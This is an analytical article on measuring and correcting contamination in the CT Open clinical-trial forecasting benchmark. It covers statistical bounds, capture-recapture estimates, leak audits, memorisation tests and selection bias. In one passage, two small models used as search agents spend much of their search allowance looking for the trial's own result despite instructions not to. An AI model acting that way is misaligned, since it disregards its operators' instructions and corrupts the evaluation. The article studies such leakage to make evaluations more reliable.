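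Whether the trial was contaminated depends on what was public, not on what a model knew, so none of these tests settles the question. CT Open counts partial results, so the trial was contaminated if the photograph shows what it seems to show. Wang and colleagues removed it as a precaution. The trial had also passed the Embase search, perhaps because the poster's abstract contained no results or because Embase doesn't cover that conference.

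The manual review can miss early results too. GPT-5's search tool probably misses some of the same results as GPT-5.2's, which the pipeline uses. The Google searches are more independent, because the pipeline's keyword search uses Brave. If the researchers recognised only 80% of contaminated trials, the true rate would be about 1.25 times the measured rate. A builder could estimate this percentage by adding trials with known early results to the review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

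### How much 49 out of 50 proves

Wang and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is "at least 98%" accurate. This is true of the sample, where 49 or 50 of the 50 trials were clean, but it is only an estimate for the full test sets. Another random sample of 50 might have contained three or four contaminated trials.

With one contaminated trial in 50, the exact 95% confidence interval for residual contamination runs from about 0.05% to 10.7%. If 10.7% of trials were contaminated, a sample of 50 would include at most one of them only 2.5% of the time. The two test sets have 554 trials, so as many as 59 could be contaminated. If the photograph doesn't count as an earlier result, the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, or up to 39 trials. Both intervals are slightly too wide because the 50 trials were a sizeable part of a small collection.

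Removing the ambiguous trial makes little difference, because the sample was meant to estimate contamination among the roughly 500 trials that nobody reviewed by hand, and those are still in the test sets.

To show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of trials are clean, a builder would need to review about 150 trials and find none contaminated, or about 240 and find one contaminated. Test sets as small as CT Open's would need somewhat fewer. At two to four hours each, reviewing 150 trials would take 300 to 600 hours, compared with 100 to 200 for the existing review.

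### What a review of passed trials leaves out

The manual review covered only trials that had passed the pipeline, so it measures residual contamination. It does not measure *sensitivity* (the share of contaminated trials that the pipeline catches) or the share of clean trials that the pipeline wrongly removes. The word "accuracy" could also mislead readers into thinking that the pipeline makes the right decision about 98% of all trials.

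Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 trials, 800 of them contaminated. The check catches 98% of the contaminated trials and lets 90% of the clean ones pass:

| | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 784 | 20 | 804 |
| Passed | 16 | 180 | 196 |
| **Total** | **800** | **200** | **1,000** |

Of the 196 trials that pass, 16 are contaminated, or about 8%. The check misses only 2% of contaminated trials, but the share among those that pass is four times as high because there were so few clean trials to begin with. In general,

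residual contamination = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*t*],

where *p* is the share of trials contaminated at the start, *s* is the sensitivity and *t* is the share of clean trials that pass. In the example, *p* is 0.8, *s* is 0.98 and *t* is 0.9.

The same residual contamination can therefore come from very different checks. With *t* still at 0.9, these combinations all leave 2% of the passing trials contaminated:

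| Contaminated at the start | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 83.5% |
| 2% | 10% |

The check in the last row is useless because it removes a tenth of the contaminated trials and a tenth of the clean ones, as random selection would. A reviewer could still easily find that 49 of 50 passing trials are clean, because nearly all the trials were clean before the check.

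The share of CT Open's candidate trials that had an earlier result is unknown but probably high. About 2,000 trials pass the first screen, but the final test sets contain only 314 and 240. Some of the others were excluded because of false positives or because their published results couldn't answer any question, but many probably had an earlier result. If so, the pipeline would need very good sensitivity, which it may have, to keep such trials out of the test sets.

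The rate of residual contamination in the live challenges may differ from the rate in these two test sets. For the retrospective sets, a trial's first result could appear at any time between the cutoff and the day of the search. In a live challenge, it must appear within three months, which could make clean trials a smaller share of those with results. If the contaminated share before the check in the example rose from 80% to 90%, the same check would leave 17% of the passing trials contaminated instead of 8%. The organisers partly offset this by choosing trials likely to report during the window, but they would still need a new manual review for the live challenges.

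### Checking removed trials and known cases

A builder can estimate how many clean trials the pipeline wrongly removes by reviewing a random sample of all removed trials. This takes much less time than reviewing trials that passed, because the reviewer can start with the document that triggered the removal. If that document doesn't contain an earlier result, the reviewer has to search for other early reports before calling the trial clean.

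Wrong removals can be a small share of all removals but a larger share of the clean trials. In the example, only 20 of the 804 removed trials were clean, or 2.5%, so a sample of 50 removed trials would include about one. Those 20 were a tenth of all the clean trials. A builder who reviews samples of both removed and kept trials can estimate all four numbers in the table and calculate the sensitivity from them.

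A more direct way to measure sensitivity is to add trials with known early reports and count how many the pipeline removes. Librarians test literature searches in a similar way. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* describes how reviewers collect studies they already know are relevant and check how many a search finds. The guide advises against collecting these studies from the databases the search will use, because the test would then leave out studies that those databases lack.

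For CT Open, a builder could use company archives, conference programmes and trade newspapers to collect 200 trials with early reports, then run the whole pipeline on them. If it removed 190, its sensitivity to such reports would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 98%. The builder should also check which document led to each removal, because the pipeline could miss the real press release and remove the trial only by luck, based on a misdated page.

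The choice of planted trials affects the estimate. A result from five years before the cutoff has probably spread to many websites, so the pipeline has many chances to find it. Trials whose only early report appeared shortly before the cutoff would be a harder test. The builder should also include trials whose only early report is a conference abstract, a line in a company's accounts or a page in Chinese, and give the sensitivity for each kind separately. The test still can't include reports that nobody has found.

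### Estimating the total from two searches

*Capture–recapture* compares two searches to estimate how many earlier results both missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population. Webster and Kemp (2012) apply the method to literature searches in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*.

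Suppose that search A finds an early result for 80 trials and search B for 60, with 50 trials in common. A found 50 of B's 60 trials, or 83%. If A also found 83% of all contaminated trials, there must be 96 in total, because 80 is 83% of 96. In general, the estimated total is A's number times B's number, divided by the number in common:

80 × 60 / 50 = 96

Together the two searches found 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 different trials, so they missed about six.

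This estimate is rough. Webster and Kemp derive a better formula for two searches that both try to find everything. It adds one to the number of trials only A found and one to the number only B found, multiplies the two sums, and divides by the number both found. Here that is 31 × 11 / 50, or about 6.8 missed trials, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The uncertainty grows quickly when the overlap is small. In one of their examples, two lists of 21 and 19 entries have one in common, which gives an estimated total of 438 and an undefined standard deviation.

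The searches also need to be free of false positives. If 10 of the trials that only A flagged turned out to be clean, the simple formula's estimate would fall from six missed trials to four. A builder should therefore confirm each flagged trial before comparing the searches.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, used the method to judge how complete a systematic review's literature search was. Their example had two sets of 150 and 123 papers, with 115 in common. Webster and Kemp calculate that about three papers were missing from both sets. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* tests whether reviewers can use the method to decide when to stop searching. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, use a related estimator to decide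 when people can stop reading the papers that a machine learning system suggests. The estimator performed well in simulations on several datasets.

Capture–recapture can also test how well software matches records. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (2019), Marshall, Marshall and colleagues used several methods to link studies in Cochrane reviews to their PubMed records, and estimated that together these methods had retrieved 98.8% of the linked records.

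All of these estimates are too low if the searches tend to find the same trials. Suppose there are another 24 contaminated trials whose only early reports are in photographs or on pages that neither search can open. The searches still find 80 and 60 trials, with 50 in common, so the formula still gives 96. But the true total is now 120, and the searches have missed 30 trials instead of six. Webster and Kemp warn that when some items are much harder to find than others, both searchers will overestimate how thorough they were.

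The formula uses B's finds to test A, so if B mostly finds widely reported trials, which A also finds easily, A looks better than it is. The opposite can happen when the two searches specialise. For example, a database lookup finds journal articles and a news search finds press releases, so their overlap may be small even if each is thorough, and the estimate may be too high.

A builder can see how much dependence matters by repeating the calculation with different *odds ratios*. The odds ratio is B's odds of finding a trial that A found, divided by B's odds of finding one that A missed. It is 1 if the searches are independent. In the example, the number of trials missed by both searches is six times the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 3 gives 18 and one of 5 gives 30.

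*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varies the dependence in a similar way for an estimate of casualties. Weak dependence hardly changed the estimate, while stronger dependence raised it. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to calculate an interval for the total from a limit on the dependence, so a builder doesn't need to know its exact strength.

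A third search helps to detect dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count cases of disease, strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason, but found only one study that used three. CT Open already has two suitable searches, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both search for the same trials before the pipeline removes any. The keyword search could be the third if the builder also ran it on trials that the language models had flagged. Even three searches cannot account for reports that none of them can reach, so a builder should treat the result as a minimum.

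### Auditing documents instead of items

*OracleProto* is a framework for testing forecasters on events that have already happened. The forecasters search the web with a date limit, and a language model then removes any result that seems to contain later information. To measure how much still got through, *OracleProto* used a larger audit of 10,000 search results drawn at random from those that remained.

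GPT-6.1-Sol flagged 137 of these results, or 1.37%, as stating a fact from after the date limit. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the model had not flagged.

Without the second check, nobody would know how many leaks the model had overlooked, but the check still leaves some uncertainty. It found no leaks in 1,000 results, so the 95% interval runs up to about 0.37%. At that rate, there would be 36 more leaks among the 9,863 results that the model had passed, and the share of leaks in the sample could be as high as 1.7%. The developers note that the check does not establish what share of all leaks the model caught.

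This 1.37% can't be compared with the one ambiguous trial in CT Open's sample of 50, because *OracleProto*'s audit counts documents and CT Open's review counts items. A question is exposed if any one of its documents reveals the answer. In a related experiment with four models, about seven results per attempt remained after filtering, on average. If 1.37% of results leaked and the leaks were spread evenly, about 9% of attempts would include at least one. The share would be lower if the leaks were concentrated on a few questions. *OracleProto*'s audit also counted any later fact as a leak, even if it didn't help answer the question.

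An audit of documents can also miss an item whose answer was already public. One of *OracleProto*'s questions asks for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date is 8 June, so forecasters could read anything published up to 7 June. A race report naming all three drivers appeared on 7 June. Because the report was within the date limit, the audit's rule would not count it as a leak. The developers kept the question in the benchmark and described the problem.

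Like CT Open's manual review, the audit covered only what had passed. In the experiment with four models, the filter kept 40% to 43% of the search results. The audit did not measure how many of the removed results were harmless, although the developers know that some were schedules and predictions that the audit would have allowed.

CT Open could borrow the audit's two-step design. A newer search agent could look for early results for all 554 trials. People could then check every report it found and a random sample of the trials where it found nothing. This would focus the slow manual work on the trials most likely to be contaminated, and the random sample would show roughly how many the agent had missed.

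## What the remaining errors do to benchmark scores

A contaminated item that stays in a benchmark raises the score of any system that knows or can find its result. Suppose a share *c* of the questions is contaminated. If a system answers a share *a* of the clean questions correctly and a share *b* of the contaminated ones, its measured accuracy is

(1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*,

which is *c*(*b* − *a*) above its true accuracy. Take a system that predicts 65% of results correctly and gets 95% of known results right. If 2% of the questions are contaminated, its measured accuracy is 65.6%, and if 10% are, it is 68%. At 10.7%, the upper end of the range that CT Open's manual review allows, the gain is 3.2 points.

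The 95% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on how the system gets the result. A search agent that opens the right press release may be right almost every time, but a model that relies on memory is less reliable. When Fezzi asked four models to recall whether cancer trials had been completed, their definite answers were right 72–87% of the time. With those values for *b*, 10% contamination adds only 0.7 to 2.2 points. *b* is also an average over all contaminated questions, including those whose early report the model never saw.

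### Small gaps between models

Even a gain of this size can matter, because the leading models on CT Open score close together. Wang and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on each possible answer, so a model that always says yes to a yes-or-no question scores 50%. They use three kinds of question. *Superiority* questions ask whether a treatment did significantly better than its comparator, *Endpoint* questions ask whether the trial or one of its arms met an endpoint, and *Comparative Effect* questions ask whether one treatment was better, worse or no different. Without search tools, three of the models scored as follows, on average over three runs:

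| Test set and question type | Questions | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, Superiority | 470 | 68.3% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Winter, Endpoint | 80 | 70.2% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Winter, Comparative Effect | 55 | 51.5% | 54.7% | 54.8% |
| Summer, Superiority | 662 | 71.9% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Summer, Endpoint | 146 | 59.5% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Summer, Comparative Effect | 49 | 59.8% | 64.5% | 49.6% |

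On Superiority questions, by far the largest group, the best and worst of these models are 2.9 points apart in Winter and 1.8 in Summer. A 3-point gain for one model could change their ranking.

Missed announcements can change the ranking because they don't help every system equally. A model can have learned the result only if its training cutoff is later than the announcement. Simple statistical models gain least. On the Summer Superiority questions, a logistic regression trained on registry data, which has little or no way of recalling a press release, scored 73.1%, just 0.6 points below GPT-5. Even slight contamination could account for GPT-5's lead.

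Models with web access could gain the most from these errors. CT Open's search agents see only pages dated before the benchmark's cutoff, which normally keeps results out. But if the check missed a result published before the cutoff, the date filter lets it through.

The agents' scores are somewhat reassuring. When Wang and colleagues gave o3-mini a search tool, its balanced accuracy on the Winter set fell slightly on Superiority questions and by 3.6 points on Endpoint questions, but rose by 4.2 points on Comparative Effect questions. It should have improved more consistently if many early results had been easy to find. The instructions told agents not to look for the trial's own result, but two small open-weight models used much of their search allowance to do so. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, had a lower F1 score with search than without it on two of the three question types in both test sets.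 Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that searching can't solve the benchmark, but the evidence is weak because these models are small and a better agent might find pages they miss.

### What models remember about trials

Fezzi tested how much language models remember about 675 Phase 3 cancer trials, 166 of which had stopped early. The task was to estimate the probability that each trial would be completed, which is different from predicting whether the drug works. In the larger collection these trials came from, lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 15.7% of the stopped trials.

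In one test, Fezzi gave the models a trial's design, including its treatments, endpoints and eligibility criteria, but not its title, registration number or enrolment. Fezzi then asked whether they recognised the trial and, if so, what its registration number was. The models returned the exact number for 43–69% of the trials. Nobody can work out an eight-digit number from a design, so the models must have memorised these trials. The yes-or-no answers were much less informative, because each model answered yes for 89–99% of the trials.

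The models also seemed to use memorized information in their forecasts. They did almost as well with only the registration number and title as with the full design. Fezzi measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen completed trial a higher probability of completion than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.887 with only the number and title and 0.899 with the full design. It did better on trials whose registration number it could give (0.919) than on the others (0.849), but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no such difference.

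Fezzi also found a leak in the registry records. A trial's record shows the sponsor's planned enrolment while the trial is running and the actual enrolment once it ends. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned number, compared with 102% for completed trials. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gave an AUC of 0.755, while planned enrolment was no better than guessing.

A search for earlier results would not catch this leak, because the information supplied with the question contains the answer. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps past versions of its records, so a builder can avoid the leak by using the version from before the outcome. CT Open leaves enrolment out of its language-model prompts but gives it to its statistical models. The leak probably matters little there, because shuffling the enrolment figures lowered one such model's F1 score by only about 0.001, and the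 questions aren't about completion.

A common test for memory, comparing older trials with newer ones by the date their results reached the registry, fails if the newer trials could also be in the model's training data. This was the case in Fezzi, where all 675 trials had finished collecting their main data before Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff. Claude named 66% of the trials whose results were posted from 2025 onwards, almost the same share as for all trials. Its AUC hardly fell from the oldest group (0.915) to the newest (0.886), but remembering trials in every group would produce the same pattern.

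Comparing the models with a program that can't remember trials doesn't solve the problem. Fezzi used a *gradient-boosted tree*, a statistical model trained on registry data. Its AUC fell from 0.789 in the oldest group to 0.550 in the newest because it relied mostly on enrolment, which no longer leaked the result in the newest group. The stopped trials there had run longer and enrolled more patients than the completed ones. The drop therefore doesn't show that newer trials are harder to predict.

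Fezzi therefore collected 136 other trials whose status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Every model did worse on them:

| Model | Exact numbers returned | AUC on the 675 trials | AUC on the 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 |

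Both AUC columns are for prompts without enrolment. The lower scores could mean that the models had been relying on memory, or that the later trials are harder to predict. The later trials do differ from the others, and some had ended long before their status changed; 27 reached primary completion before 2024.

The differences between models don't seem to come from memory. Claude has a later training cutoff than GPT-5.5, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the later trials that GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on those trials, but it was only 0.01 there and 0.24 on the 43 trials that neither model could have seen. Only nine of those 43 trials had stopped, so the larger lead may be partly chance. Still, Fezzi's comparison shows that a later training cutoff need not raise a model's score.

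### Claude Opus 4.5 on CT Open's two test sets

Wang and colleagues deliberately ran a similar comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 could have learned some of the Winter results in training, while the Summer results should have been new to it. The model beat o3-mini and GPT-5 on Endpoint and Comparative Effect questions in the Winter set, but came last on both by balanced accuracy in the Summer set.

Recall would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. In the Winter set, only 14 of the 80 Endpoint questions have the answer no, and accuracy on those 14 counts for half of the balanced accuracy score. Getting one more of them right adds 3.6 points, which is more than Opus 4.5's 2.6-point lead over GPT-5. The Comparative Effect scores are even less stable. In the Summer set, one of the three possible answers is correct for just one question, so that question determines a third of the score.

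The two sets also differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues flag only Opus 4.5's Winter scores as possibly contaminated, but both models scored lower on Endpoint questions in Summer than in Winter. Opus 4.5's score was 22.4 points lower and GPT-5's was 19.4 points lower. If GPT-5's fall reflects the change in difficulty, only the remaining 3 points of Opus 4.5's fall could be due to recall.

The same calculation for Superiority questions gives the opposite result. Opus 4.5 scored 4.8 points higher on the Summer set than on the Winter set, while GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points higher. Wang and colleagues say Opus 4.5 beat both rivals in accuracy on these questions in Winter, but their table shows GPT-5 ahead. Opus 4.5 may have remembered some results, but we can't tell from the scores. It may also have seen few of them, because training data usually contains relatively little text from the last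 months before a cutoff.

### High scores without a leak

Many results are easy to guess, so a high score is not in itself a sign of contamination. Li and colleagues showed this while selecting papers for BioStudyBench. They gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers that first appeared after its training cutoff. Without data or tools, the model had to predict the direction of each finding and whether it was statistically significant.

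GPT-6 Sol was right on both counts for 83% of the significant findings. The rate was nearly as high (81%) for those it had labeled as unknown. It was about the same for papers from July, August and September 2026. If the model's correct answers had come from training on papers published just after its official cutoff, its success rate would probably have fallen over those months.

The model did well partly because it usually predicted a significant effect. It did so for 80% of all the papers and for 61% of those that had found none, and it was right about only 16% of the null findings. Among significant findings, it did best on those from much-studied datasets, such as a long-running survey of older people in China (93% correct), and worst on those from certain genetic studies (62%).

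A builder can measure how much of a score comes from such guesses by running the same questions without the information the system is supposed to use. In BioStudyBench, models with no data passed 24–51% of the 25 tasks, compared with 56–95% when they could download and analyse the data. For CT Open, a useful baseline would be a model that sees only the outcome measure and the type of drug. But a strong baseline makes contamination harder to notice, because if a model can already predict 83% of results, knowing them can add at most 17 points on the contaminated questions.

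### Estimating leakage from scores

Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does worse on the later ones, they conclude that it memorised some of the earlier answers. This comparison can mislead whether or not the scores drop.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) wrote two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics papers. For the first, a language model turned theorems into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from after their cutoffs. For the second, the researchers removed words from the papers' abstracts and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three scored lower on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The models may well have seen the earlier papers, but this helped only when the question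 repeated the original wording. CT Open's questions come from registry records and don't quote the reports that answer them, so similar scores before and after a model's cutoff would not show that the test set is free of results that were already public.

A drop can also appear without a leak. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training data, but four of the models did significantly better on the older questions. A model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even if it has memorised nothing. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

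They propose two ways to get the missing information. The first looks for a sudden change in the score at the training cutoff, since general knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop at once. The second compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers, as was done with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If the assumptions hold and the comparison covers the whole test, the builder can subtract the estimated gain from the score.

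Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, except that only one copy also saw documents stating the answers to forecasting questions. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. If CT Open's pipeline misses that a trial's result was already public, the trial probably has few early reports, so a model that learned from them in training may gain little. A search agent, however, needs to find only one such report to learn the result. The forecaster that El Lahib and colleagues tested cut its Brier score by more than half after reading a few pages that revealed the answer.

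Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found a sudden change only for GPT-5.5. Its advantage over real-time forecasts by related models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Only 60 questions were from before the cutoff, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five other models that had seemed to do better on older questions, but the tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

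These methods work less well for early results that a pipeline has missed, because those trials also have the wrong date. If a company announced a result in 2023 but the benchmark dates it to 2025, the trial may be among the questions treated as clean. Zhang and Stadie note that outcomes effectively settled before their official date make the change at the cutoff look smaller.

A more direct approach would use the trials that CT Open has already removed. The builder could confirm that some of them had early results, write questions about those trials, and compare each model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on clean trials of similar difficulty. This would give an estimate of *b* for the accuracy formula, though probably too high a one, because the pipeline finds widely reported results more easily than obscure ones.

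### Which trials remain

Even if it never made a mistake, the check would also affect scores by removing trials whose results companies announced early. For example, a company may report success after an interim analysis, years before the final data. If companies announce successes this way more often than failures, the remaining trials will include too many failures.

Requiring a result to appear soon after the cutoff can have the opposite effect, because positive results tend to appear sooner. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees*, a systematic review, describes one group of studies in which the median time to publication was 25 months for positive results and 38.5 months for negative ones. In another group, the mean was 62 months for positive results and 82 for negative ones. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication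 Bias* includes several studies in which negative results also took longer, but a study of 53 trials found no significant difference (32 months against 36).

Sponsors sometimes deliberately delay publication. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* examines internal documents from a lawsuit over the drug gabapentin. An international trial of the drug for diabetic nerve pain had found no significant effect on its primary outcome. Marketing staff appear to have held back the article on that trial so that two trials with significant results could be published first.

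These studies measure how long results take to appear in a journal, and most of the evidence is old. The gap may be smaller for press releases, since a publicly traded company may have to announce an important failure as promptly as a success.

A reporting delay changes the mix of results only if the builder limits which trials can enter. Suppose ten trials succeed and ten fail every month, and that successes take six months to report and failures take twelve. A three-month window then includes 30 successes and 30 failures, though the failures finished earlier. But if the builder considers only trials that finished in the nine months before the window opened, the same window includes 30 successes and no failures. The effect on CT Open's live challenges therefore depends on how the organisers decide which trials are "likely to report".

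Trials that never report results are missing from the benchmark no matter what window it uses. According to Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, 47% of trials remain unpublished, and trials with positive results are more likely to be published. Some unpublished trials do have results on a registry, which CT Open can use.

In CT Open, the answer is yes for 64% of Superiority questions in Winter and 60% in Summer, and for 83% and 75% of Endpoint questions. These figures don't show whether the selection favours positive results, because nobody knows the share for all comparable trials. The answer-writing step may also favour positive results, because it drops questions that the published results can't settle, and a company whose trial met its endpoint has more reason to say so clearly.

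A system can't get a high balanced accuracy by always saying yes. But training or adjusting a forecaster on such a benchmark could still make it too optimistic about trials in general. To check for this, a builder could take all trials that finished in a given month, follow them for several years, and compare their results with those in the benchmark.

### When the choice of questions reveals the answer

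A system can sometimes work out an answer from a question's inclusion in the benchmark. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher in 2025 chooses it to test a model because it has already resolved, the answer must be no, since the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026.

They found the same problem in existing datasets. One contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A no could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% of the answers were trivial to infer. Searching for results published before the cutoff would not reveal this problem, because the answers can be inferred even if nobody had published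 them by then.

Questions written from news articles can give away answers too, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one dataset, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using such shortcuts.

Clinical trials are less vulnerable because both successes and failures can be reported early. A committee may stop a trial if the drug is clearly working or clearly not working. But if positive results appear sooner than negative ones, a trial that reported during the window is more likely to have a yes answer.

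This affects live challenges as well. Entrants don't know which trials will report results during the window, but CT Open scores only those that do. An entrant therefore loses nothing by answering every question as if the trial will report in time. For a trial that isn't due to finish for years, that means predicting what results an unexpectedly early announcement would contain.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the builder could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. For clinical trials, a builder could choose a group of trials by completion date and wait until nearly all of them have reported, whatever the result. This would take much longer than three months. Results would also have more time to leak before scoring, so the builder would have to collect all predictions at the start.
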